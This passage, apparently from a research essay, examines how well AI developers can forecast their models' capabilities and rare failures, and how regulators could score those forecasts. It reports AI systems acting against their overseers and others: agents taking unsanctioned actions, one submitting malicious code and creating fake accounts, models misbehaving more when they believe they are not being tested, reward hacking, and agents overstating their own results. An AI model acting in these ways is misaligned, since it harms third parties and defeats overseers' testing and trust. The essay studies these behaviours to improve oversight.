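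When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. They also tested it on 27 newer models, using only data from before each model's release plus five of that model's own scores, and the median error was 4.83 points.

The scores came from many sources with different testing methods, so some of the error belongs to the data. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, avoided this problem by running 65 models through the same testing software. Their method picks each question according to how the model answered the previous ones. After only 16 questions, it predicted a new model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. (Their main analysis left out models that reason at length before answering.)

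### The outsider's baseline

Suppose Alder publishes five benchmark scores for a new model and forecasts twenty others, typically missing by 4 points. An outsider who has never used the model could enter the five scores in a spreadsheet of other companies' results and probably get within about 4.8 points, so Alder's accuracy doesn't by itself show deep knowledge of the model. Applying the skill formula to these typical errors gives Alder a skill of 1 − 4 ÷ 4.8, or about 17%.

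Alder would have to get its typical error down to 2.4 points to reach 50%, and the tests may not be precise enough for that. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a model's score can vary by 1 to 3 points between identical runs, and by more than 5 points between different testing programs. This leaves a developer little room to predict better than an outsider, so forecasts of standard benchmark scores are a poor way to tell whether the developer has any special insight.

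A regulator can make prediction harder for the outsider by using new tests. The spreadsheet can't predict a model's score on a benchmark without other models' scores on it, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos required at least eight. It would be useless for ten batches of tax questions that nobody had run on any model. The regulator could then create a fair baseline by running the batches on several other companies' models and keeping the results sealed.

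Before a model has any scores, forecasters have to rely on the general pace of progress, which outsiders can also predict well. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast in a survey was mostly accurate for benchmarks related to AI research and development. But the participants forecast progress across the field, which is easier than forecasting one company's next model.

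### A result that experts did not expect

A model's behavior follows general progress less closely than its capabilities do, and some changes in behavior surprise even experts. In 2025, researchers found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by encouraging users to harm themselves or declaring that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment.

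Before publishing, Owain Evans and his colleagues ran a small survey asking other researchers to judge how expected such results would be, without revealing that they had already found them. Evans told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that the respondents had not expected the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, describes the survey as showing an alarming gap in researchers' understanding.

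The survey's timing makes it valuable, since nobody could claim afterward to have known all along. But judging how expected a result is doesn't produce a probability that anyone can score. The survey also covered only one discovery, which the team already found surprising. Researchers have little reason to survey their colleagues about results that everyone expected, so the survey can't show how often experts are wrong about model behavior.

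### Comparing forecasters of behavior

*Strangers to Themselves* compared 15 ways of predicting behavior, using 12 models and nine evaluations. Each evaluation measures a behavior under several conditions. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, and each condition is an academic subject. A forecaster predicts the rate for every subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the results, and 0 means they are unrelated.

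The researchers tuned each method on part of the data, then scored it once on the rest. Here are some of the average correlations.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own results under other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different AI model, given those same results | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
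| The model, given those questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

Asking a model to predict its own behavior was of little use. Its forecasts about itself were no more accurate than its forecasts about AI agents in general, and another model given the same past results predicted its behavior better. When working from a description, models also predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

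The best forecast was an average of the other models' results, which used no information about the model being predicted. Like the outsider's spreadsheet, this is a baseline that a developer should have to beat. It predicted reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the way a task is graded, very well, with a correlation of 0.89. But it failed on an evaluation of whether agents violate policies, with a correlation of −0.09. Evaluations of this kind looked promising for testing developers because models differ so much on them. However, none of the 15 methods scored above 0.24 on this one, so it is unclear whether anyone can predict the results well enough for the test to be fair. The task was harder because forecasters saw only the opening of each agent's task.

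The researchers also had an AI model write new scenarios similar to those in the evaluations, then ran the evaluated models on them. The models' behavior in these scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with their behavior in the real evaluations, although the correlation reached 0.56 for an evaluation of agents acting against their operators' interests. If this holds more widely, letting Alder's forecasters query their model on questions they wrote themselves might tell them surprisingly little about how it would behave on the regulator's batches. OpenAI's simulations had the advantage of starting from real users' messages.

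The study measured whether forecasters could tell which conditions would have higher rates, which a forecaster can do well while underestimating every rate. It had no human forecasters, so it can't show whether the people who trained a model would beat the average of other models. The experiments on explanations can't show this either, because their human volunteers hadn't built the models. A regulator could find out by giving a developer's staff and a team from a rival company the same descriptions of the tests and scoring both groups' predictions. If the rivals did just as well, the developer's inside knowledge would not be improving its forecasts.

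### Can AI forecast how another model's training will go?

A developer might prefer to have an AI system make the forecasts, since it could produce hundreds of them cheaply. How well this works depends largely on whether the system is forecasting another model's results or its own.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts about other models. They collected 682 real training runs, showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and asked for a prediction of the rest of the curve. The baseline repeated the last value seen, so a skill of 0.66 means the forecaster's error was about a third of the baseline's.

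On smooth loss curves, the best AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a skill score of 0.66. The best curve-fitting program, which used no information about the experiment, scored 0.62. AI had a much larger lead on the noisy curves from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The best AI system scored 0.43 on these, and the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison scored 0.13. About a third of that lead came from reading the experiment's description and code.

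Forecasts from the strongest systems also seemed to reflect some knowledge of how training works. Zhao and colleagues trained models with code changes that took effect only after the part of the run shown to the forecasters. Given descriptions of the changes, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the end of the visible part would have been right 46% of the time.

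But no system could reliably tell in advance which runs would fail. All the methods also lost most of their skill on runs shared online that had few measurements. A developer could use such forecasts to save computing power, but they would be a poor early warning of failure. They also predict loss and reward, which are more regular than most of the behavior a regulator would ask about.

### Can AI forecast the quality of its own work?

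AI agents have done worse when forecasting their own results. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The agents could test their work on some cases, but the final score came from hidden ones. After each run, the researchers showed the model a log of its work and asked it to forecast its score on the hidden cases, with a range it was 80% sure would contain the result.

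All 14 models were overconfident. They overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average, and their 80% ranges contained the hidden score in only 55% of runs. The score fell below the range in 44% of runs, which accounts for nearly all the misses.

The agents were in much the same position as Alder in Chan's procedure. A simple baseline is to assume that the hidden score will equal the score on the visible cases. On tasks where the agents knew their visible scores, this baseline would have been 20.4 points too high on average. The agents' own forecasts were 18.5 points too high, so they had hardly allowed for the difference between the visible and hidden tests.

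In half the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its work wouldn't generalize, but its forecasts in those runs were just as overoptimistic as in the others. Agents tended to check their work on cases like the ones they already had, so more checking made them more confident without giving them much new information.

The forecasts were better at ranking. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast from a model's eight attempts at a task would capture 41% of the improvement available from picking the best one in hindsight. In Murphy's terms, the agents had some resolution but poor reliability, so a judge could improve their forecasts by lowering them all. The right correction varied by model, though. Gemini 4 Argon overestimated by 40 points, about twice the average.

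These tasks may also make agents look more overconfident than they usually are, because Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading agent already scored well. The remaining tasks would tend to be harder than they look.

Agents also struggled in Wang, Wan and colleagues' *ArchEval* (2026), which tests them on designing parts of computers. In the hardest version, an agent can't run a simulator and must predict how its design will perform before submitting it. Only one of the four agents tested, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex software, produced designs that beat the baseline on average, and even that agent passed only 15% of the checks on its performance predictions.

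Requiring an agent to make predictions doesn't necessarily help it learn either. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built an agent that had to write down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before each test of its code, then explain any difference between the prediction and the result. The agent produced a program for finding patterns in DNA that beat a standard tool. Smith then registered a plan for removing parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. The full procedure did worse than asking the same model for many separate solutions and keeping the best, and it used seven to eight times as much text. The best results came from an agent that made no predictions and saw only the problem, the required format and its last attempt.

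## Can the test say anything about rare failures?

The failures people fear most may be far rarer than anything OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.4. Suppose Alder's tax model files a fraudulent return once in every ten million conversations, which on a very busy service could still mean several a day. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N test conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

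With a million conversations, the chance is 9.5%. Alder would have to test 30 million to raise it to 95%.

A clean test, one that finds no cases, still puts a ceiling on the rate. If the true rate were 3/N, a sample of N would contain no cases only about 5% of the time. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. A million clean conversations would let Alder say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in a million, which is still 30 times the rate in the example. (Williams and colleagues set their threshold for new misbehavior at about 3 in 100,000, ten times higher than that ceiling.) *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a developer that reports "0%" without saying how many conversations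 it checked, and how it chose them, hasn't established even a ceiling.

A test that finds no failures is good evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result on 520 prompts should shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the result multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the factor is only 1.3, and at 1 in 100,000 the odds hardly change.

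Aircraft designers face the same problem. They aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, but *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that designers treat this number as a target for the safety argument, not a measured rate.

### "Never" and "one in a million"

Scoring formulas can't make up for the missing failures. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and a judge grades 100,000 replies. The table gives the total logarithmic penalty for three forecasts.

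| Forecast | No failure in the sample (90% chance) | One failure in the sample (9% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | infinite |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001 | 20.7 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 13.9 |

If a behavior occurs once in a million replies and the test samples 100,000, a forecaster who predicts "never" will outscore one who predicts the correct rate about nine times out of ten, because the behavior usually won't appear in the sample. The lead is tiny compared with the 7.7 points lost under the logarithmic score by forecasting half the true rate in the earlier example, where the behavior occurred 40 times in 100,000 replies. Under the Brier score, the lead is a trillionth of a point per reply.

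The logarithmic score is still proper, because the occasional huge penalty makes "never" the worse choice on average. But a developer releases only a few models a year, so it could deny a real danger for a long time before being penalized. Also, if the grader wrongly flags one reply in 100,000, the sample will contain about ten times as many false alarms as real failures. People can recheck the few flagged replies, but there are too many others to search for failures the grader missed.

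If a regulator grades forecasts only when something has gone wrong, forecasters face no penalty for false alarms and so have a reason to exaggerate the danger, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a proper score for tiny probabilities. An estimate that is off by a given factor gets about the same penalty at every scale, a forecast of zero gets a large but finite penalty, and the judge can choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Computing the score requires the true probability, which researchers can establish for small experimental models but not for a product in use. The score is useful for choosing between estimation methods, though the choice can depend on the penalty. When underestimates were penalized more, the method that did best under equal penalties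 could lose to one that tended to overestimate.

### Forecasting the worst query from the ten worst so far

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast rare failures from tests in which none occur. A model's replies to the same request vary, so a request it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior, and forecasts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries than the one tested.

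1. Collect some test queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p.
3. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and note what share S of the queries scored at least that high (about 1 in 1,000 for the top one, 2 in 1,000 for the next).
5. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
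6. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n, read off ψ and convert it back to a probability.

The line implies that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.03% and the worst of 1,000 has 1.8%. Then −ln p has halved, from 8 to 4. Halving it again gives 14% for the worst of 10,000 queries, and halving it once more gives 37% for the worst of 100,000. Alder could forecast that some user will find a prompt that works a third of the time, even though no prompt in its own test worked more than 2% of the time.

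The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test queries resemble the later ones. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives some reason to expect the line to stay straight. The highest values from many distributions follow one of a few shapes, one of which gives this line.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

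The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by no more than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The forecasts could serve as a rough warning, but a regulator couldn't rely on any single one. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because estimating the chance of *any* useful answer takes many samples per query. In a smaller experiment that sampled full replies, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

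### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the computation needed to estimate how often rare failures occur. They first showed that testing a single reply to each request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

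Their method is importance sampling, in which one deliberately samples from a skewed source and corrects for the skew afterward.

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations in a direction associated with harmful replies.
2. Keep it close to the original, for example by letting the original take over after the first few words.
3. Sample replies from this version and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
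4. Weight each harmful reply by (the original's probability of writing it) ÷ (the unsafe version's probability of writing it).
5. Add up the weights and divide by the number of samples.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in ten. In 500 samples, the unsafe version gives about 50 harmful replies with an average weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful replies.

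The main assumption is that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has a failure that the unsafe version almost never produces, the samples will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low.

Across five open models, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The smallest estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, remain unchecked because 10,000 samples without a failure can only show that a probability is probably below 3 in 10,000. Small changes in wording also had large effects. One model had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance after a harmless-looking rewording.

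Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. The forecasts were close, but the test was easy because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

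Outsiders can estimate how likely rare behavior is with the method in Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues' *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which needs only a model's replies. For example, the method finds the prompts that produce the most extreme tenth of replies, then searches near those prompts for the most extreme tenth of the new replies. It multiplies the shares together, so three such steps reach a one-in-1,000 event. Eshra and colleagues tested it on runaway, overlong replies from GPT-5.4 and other models. But the prompts are artificial strings of words, so they warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use.

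### When the extrapolation breaks

Jones and colleagues drew their test and "deployment" queries from the same pool, so their second assumption was true by design. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested.

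A rare kind of input can cause this even when both sets come from the same source. In another of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts used an optimized attack. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and a forecaster who has seen only those can't know how the model will handle the attack.

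New tools and new users create inputs of this sort. If Alder starts letting its model submit tax returns, none of the old conversations will contain an opportunity to submit a false one. In July 2026, for example, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models that had live internet access, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval.

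A model may also act differently when an opportunity is real, which is a practical form of Hubinger's worry about untestable cases. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. In it, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. That difference would make tests underestimate the risk. Tests can also overestimate it, because a model that believes nothing is real may attack more readily. In AISI's follow-up simulations, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Adding more test queries doesn't remove either bias.

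### What a developer could still forecast

A developer can forecast milder behavior that tends to come before a serious failure. Suppose Alder's model drafts a false figure in one conversation in 1,000 and submits one in 10,000 of those drafts. Submitting a false figure is then the one-in-ten-million failure, which a sample of a million conversations would probably miss. The same sample would contain about 1,000 false drafts, so a judge could easily score a forecast of how often the model writes them.

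It is hard to predict a rare failure from how often a model takes the first step toward it, because models differ in how often they go further. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how far each went through five stages, from investigating an outside party to trying to deliver malicious code to it. All eight often investigated, but Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-5.5 in none.

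So a regulator should ask the developer for a forecast at every stage, and for the reason it expects the model to stop. When GPT-5.5 gave up, it mostly cited practical obstacles, which a better tool could remove, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside its task. Testers can also start a model at a later stage, for instance with a false return already drafted, to measure how often it takes the next step. The developer would still have to estimate how often real use reaches that stage.

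Alder could also register the worst elicitation probability it expects among 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries. A judge can check all four forecasts, and if the errors grow at each step, nobody should trust the same extrapolation at a billion queries. Developers can forecast the results of repeated attempts at the same query in a similar way. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 attempts per harmful request to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Forecasts should cover several sample sizes because the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook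 it by the fifteenth.

Finally, a developer could forecast which minor failures in its current model will become serious in the next one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) proposes training a model to do this from the failures of earlier generations. The training would require good records of small incidents, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers set a deliberately low threshold for reporting them. Such forecasts could be scored within one product cycle if the developer names the failures before testing the new model.

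## Can a developer score well while knowing nothing about its model?

A developer can get a respectable score without studying its model. The ordinary ways of doing this are easy to block, although each rule that blocks one has a drawback. But economists and statisticians have proved that for some kinds of test, a forecaster who knows nothing can almost always pass, whatever happens.

### Ordinary ways to look good

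The simplest way to score well without knowing anything about the model is to forecast the base rate. If about 30% of the behaviors a regulator asks about usually occur, a developer that answers "30%" every time will be well calibrated, as developer A was. Copying the previous model's results often works better, because successive models from one company tend to be similar. A judge can remove both advantages by subtracting the score of a baseline that makes the same forecasts.

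This scoring method gives developers no credit for correctly predicting that a model's behavior won't change. Suppose Alder studies its new tax model for months and correctly concludes that it will invent rules as often as the old one. Alder would tie with the baseline, but so would someone who had never looked at the model and simply predicted the old rate. The regulator could add tests on which it expects a change, but it would have to guess which ones before seeing any results.

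A developer that chooses its own questions can pick ones with obvious answers. Comparing its score with a baseline's helps here too. If Alder knows the true probability, its expected lead in Brier score is the square of the baseline's error, so it gains nothing when both forecasts are 99%. But Alder could still pick questions on which the baseline is plainly out of date. If it has just given the model a calculator, anyone could guess that arithmetic errors will fall below last year's rate.

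The regulator should choose the questions and fill in the baseline's probability wherever Alder leaves a blank. An honest developer's expected lead over the baseline is never negative, so answering doesn't hurt its expected score. But the regulator has to write good questions about a model it knows less well than Alder does. Chan points out that understanding how a model generalizes in one use may not transfer to another, which favors questions about specific dangers such as cyberattacks. Simpler, artificial tasks might give clearer insight into generalization, but that insight may not apply to real use.

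The interval score discourages very wide ranges by penalizing their width. But it also penalizes a developer that honestly reports that its model is unpredictable, which may be what the regulator most needs to know. Scoring a baseline on the same question shows how much of the penalty comes from the question being hard.

A more serious problem is that a developer could privately run the hidden tests before forecasting, which could make its forecasts nearly perfect. Chan expects the temptation to do this to be stronger when a regulator gives the test than when a developer tests itself. Restrictions on the forecasters don't stop their colleagues from running close copies of the tests the week before, so the regulator should also keep the topics secret until the forecasters are in the room.

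If the regulator sends its questions to a model on Alder's servers before collecting the forecasts, Alder could read the questions and answers in its logs. To prevent this, the regulator can collect the forecasts first or run the model on its own computers, which requires a copy of the model and the equipment to run it. Such secrecy also makes the test less like the developer's real work. OpenAI's forecasters ran GPT-5.4 on old conversations because that was a sensible way to find out what it would do. A regulator that forbids this tests the developer's insight but learns less about how well the developer measures its model.

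(A developer could also change its model to fit the forecast, which calls for different safeguards.)

### Calibration without knowledge

Suppose a regulator has blocked all of these tricks and checks a long record of forecasts for calibration. Rain forecasts are calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 40% of the days given a 40% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability. A. P. Dawid gave this standard definition in 1982, and Foster and Vohra (2011) quote it in their survey, *Calibration*.

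A weaker check would compare only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how a forecaster can pass it without knowing anything about the weather. The forecaster says 50% on the first day. After that, the forecaster says 100% whenever the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. After every day, the sum of the forecasts differs from the number of rainy days by exactly half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual frequency, whatever the weather.

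Dawid's criterion can catch this trick, because it may not have rained on most of the days given a 100% chance of rain. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster with no knowledge can also satisfy the criterion, whatever the sequence of outcomes, by choosing some forecasts at random.

The randomness is essential. If an opponent, traditionally called Nature, controlled the weather and could predict each forecast, it could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be off by at least 50 points.

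To see how randomizing helps, suppose the forecaster has said 40% on ten days and 50% on ten others. It rained on six of the 40% days, which is two too many, and on three of the 50% days, which is two too few, so the total error is four days. The forecaster now flips a coin to decide which of the two numbers to say next, and the total error changes as follows.

| | If the coin picks 40% | If the coin picks 50% | On average |
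|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.05 |
| It stays dry | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.05 |

If Nature saw the coin first, it could add at least half a day to the error. Without seeing the coin, it can add only 0.05 days on average, whichever weather it picks. That would fall to 0.005 days if the two forecasts were one percentage point apart instead of ten.

For the general proof, Foster and Vohra's survey uses a game over a fixed number of days. The forecaster's penalty is Murphy's reliability term, which measures miscalibration. Suppose Nature has to reveal its plan first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then calculate each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest tenth and announce it. Over enough days, this gives nearly perfect calibration.

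The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, shows that in a game like this, a player who may randomize can do as well by committing first as by moving second. So the forecaster must have some randomized method that does about as well against every plan Nature could choose, without the knowledge of the weather that was needed in the imaginary version where Nature went first.

### Why stricter tests don't solve the problem

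A judge could look for patterns that ordinary calibration checks miss. Suppose the weather always alternates between two dry days and two wet days. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, and also on odd days and even days taken separately. But rain is certain on the day after two dry days, so checking those days separately would show that the forecasts are miscalibrated.

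Adding such checks doesn't help in the long run. Foster and Vohra describe a 2003 result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showing that a single forecasting method can eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer could carry out, on any sequence of outcomes.

In the same year, Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general theorem. Suppose a test always reaches a verdict after a fixed number of outcomes, and anyone who states the true probabilities will pass at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing can also pass with at least 95% probability, whatever the outcomes are. The proof uses a similar game, with a penalty for failing the test.

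Suppose Alder gives a separate probability for each of ten batches, and the regulator has made that 95% promise. Take any pattern of results, such as the first three batches exceeding the limit and the other seven staying under it. A single hidden coin flip might have decided between that pattern and its exact opposite, in which case each batch had a 50% chance of exceeding the limit. A forecaster who said so has to pass under both patterns, because failing under either would mean failing half the time. The same argument works for every pattern, so the regulator has to pass anyone who writes "50%" ten times, which requires no knowledge of the model.

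Olszewski and Sandroni extended the theorem to tests with no deadline, so even unlimited data doesn't solve the problem. Their result covers tests that use only the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made along the way, which includes calibration tests and many tests based on the logarithmic score. A test can have any two of these properties, but not all three:

- It is unlikely to fail someone who knows the true probabilities.
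- It uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes so far.
- Someone who knows nothing can't be nearly sure of passing.

Harsher penalties don't screen out uninformed experts either. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a contract that pays an expert for forecasts and penalizes the expert if the test rejects them. If an expert who knows the truth would accept the contract whatever the truth is, an expert who knows nothing would accept it too, even when assuming the worst about the outcomes.

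Keeping the test secret may make it harder for an ignorant forecaster to pass. Foster and Vohra note that if the judge draws a test at random from a known list, the forecaster can treat the whole draw as one test and pass that. But the forecaster must know the odds of each test being drawn. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy gives an ignorant forecaster a guaranteed chance of passing every test of this kind.

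### Beating a baseline by a hair

A pass mark can also be easy to game when any lead over the baseline is enough. In *Testable Forecasts*, Pomatto (2019) considers a test that a forecaster passes by giving the actual results a higher probability than the baseline did.

Suppose the baseline gives "yes" and "no" equal chances on ten questions. There are 1,024 possible patterns of answers, so it gives each one a probability of 1/1,024. A forecaster can cheat by choosing one pattern at random, giving it a probability of zero and dividing its share equally among the rest. Every other pattern now has a probability of 1/1,023, slightly more than the baseline gave it, so the forecaster passes 99.9% of the time.

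To do this all at once, Alder would have to submit a probability for every pattern. If it learns each result before making the next forecast, it can use ordinary forecasts instead. Suppose the pattern it wants to rule out is ten "no" answers in a row. It starts by giving "yes" a 50.05% chance and raises that number after each "no", reaching 100% for the tenth answer if the first nine are all "no". After the first "yes", it is ahead of the baseline and copies it from then on. This is much like a gambler doubling the stake after every loss and stopping after the first win.

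*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) blocks this trick by requiring the expert's forecasts to keep differing from the tester's. The rule is designed for an endless series of forecasts. With only ten or twenty forecasts, it is simpler to collect them all before revealing any results.

If Alder has to submit one probability per question in advance, it can't stop once it is ahead. Measured against a baseline of 50% on every question, a forecast that gains points under one answer loses at least as many under the other. No set of forecasts can therefore beat the baseline on both a pattern of answers and the same pattern with every answer reversed. This means blind guessing can't guarantee more than an even chance of winning.

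Baselines for rare events are easier to beat. Suppose a baseline correctly gives one of twenty behaviors a 5% chance of occurring. If Alder copies the baseline on the other nineteen and writes 4% for that one, it will beat the baseline 95% of the time, although its expected score is slightly worse.

The regulator can stop this by requiring a clear margin, such as requiring Alder to give the actual results at least 20 times the probability that the baseline gave them. If the baseline's probabilities are right, this ratio averages at most 1, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however Alder randomizes. Developer B's forecasts would have passed, since they gave the results about 110 times the probability that developer A's did.

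But a developer can know its model perfectly and still fail such a test if the model behaves as the baseline predicts. Sandroni's theorem no longer applies because the regulator no longer promises to pass everyone who knows the truth. Pomatto shows that, for a given number of outcomes and a given risk of failing true experts, some test of this general type is at least as hard to manipulate as any other.

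The margin also gives less protection if the baseline ignores correlations. Suppose the baseline treats ten batches as separate coin flips, but one habit of the model decides them all. A developer that guesses 90% for every batch has an even chance of being right about all ten. If it is right, it will have given the results about 357 times the probability that the baseline did. The regulator should count closely related batches as one question or use a baseline that allows for the correlation.

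### Using rival forecasters

A regulator learns more by judging two forecasters together than by judging each one alone. In the test from Feinberg and Stewart's *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008), the judge looks at, for example, all the times when one expert said 40% and the other said 30%. The event can't have happened both 40% and 30% of the time, so if the experts disagree often enough, at least one of them will fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities passes no matter what the rivals do. When such an expert is present, an ignorant rival fails except in a set of cases that is small in a mathematical sense defined in the paper.

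Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative testing of experts* offers a test that can identify, within a fixed time, which of two experts is informed. But Feinberg and Stewart point out that it doesn't guard against both experts being uninformed. A stricter version of Feinberg and Stewart's own test usually prevents two uninformed experts from both passing, though it can fail an informed expert and doesn't work if the experts coordinate their random choices.

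A regulator could have Alder and an outside team forecast the same model's behavior. It would need many forecasts, because reliably telling 40% from 30% takes hundreds of cases. The two teams would also have to work independently. If both used the same AI forecasting tool, they would rarely disagree, and their agreement would be weak evidence of what either team knew.

### Asking for the whole theory

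Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem doesn't cover tests that also use predictions about situations that never arise. Before seeing any results, Alder could state what it would predict in every situation: "If the inheritance batch fails, the Spanish batch has an 80% chance of failing. If it passes, the chance is 10%." In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that is unlikely to fail a correct theory and that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. According to Foster and Vohra, however, tests of this kind may take an extremely long time to catch a bluffer.

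As a practical variation, Alder could register a forecasting program that gives a prediction for any batch the regulator might write. The regulator could then choose batches Alder had never seen, which would make it harder for Alder to prepare answers for a few expected questions. The theorem doesn't cover this procedure.

The earlier theorems treat the expert's knowledge as fixed. *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (2023) allows an informed expert to acquire information, and finds that requiring falsifiable claims can then separate informed experts from uninformed ones.

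### Can bluffing be made too hard to compute?

The theorems show that a cheating strategy exists, but using it might take an impractical amount of computing. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that exploits this. The test treats the outcomes as a number followed by its factors, and fails any forecaster who didn't give correct factorizations a high probability. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster would need to factor large numbers, which no publicly known method for ordinary computers can do efficiently.

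Results about an AI model's tax answers don't contain factoring problems, so this wouldn't help Alder's regulator directly. Limits on computing also don't prevent a developer who knows nothing about its model from passing calibration tests. *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that researchers have found efficient algorithms for passing every calibration test.

### Paying only for improvement

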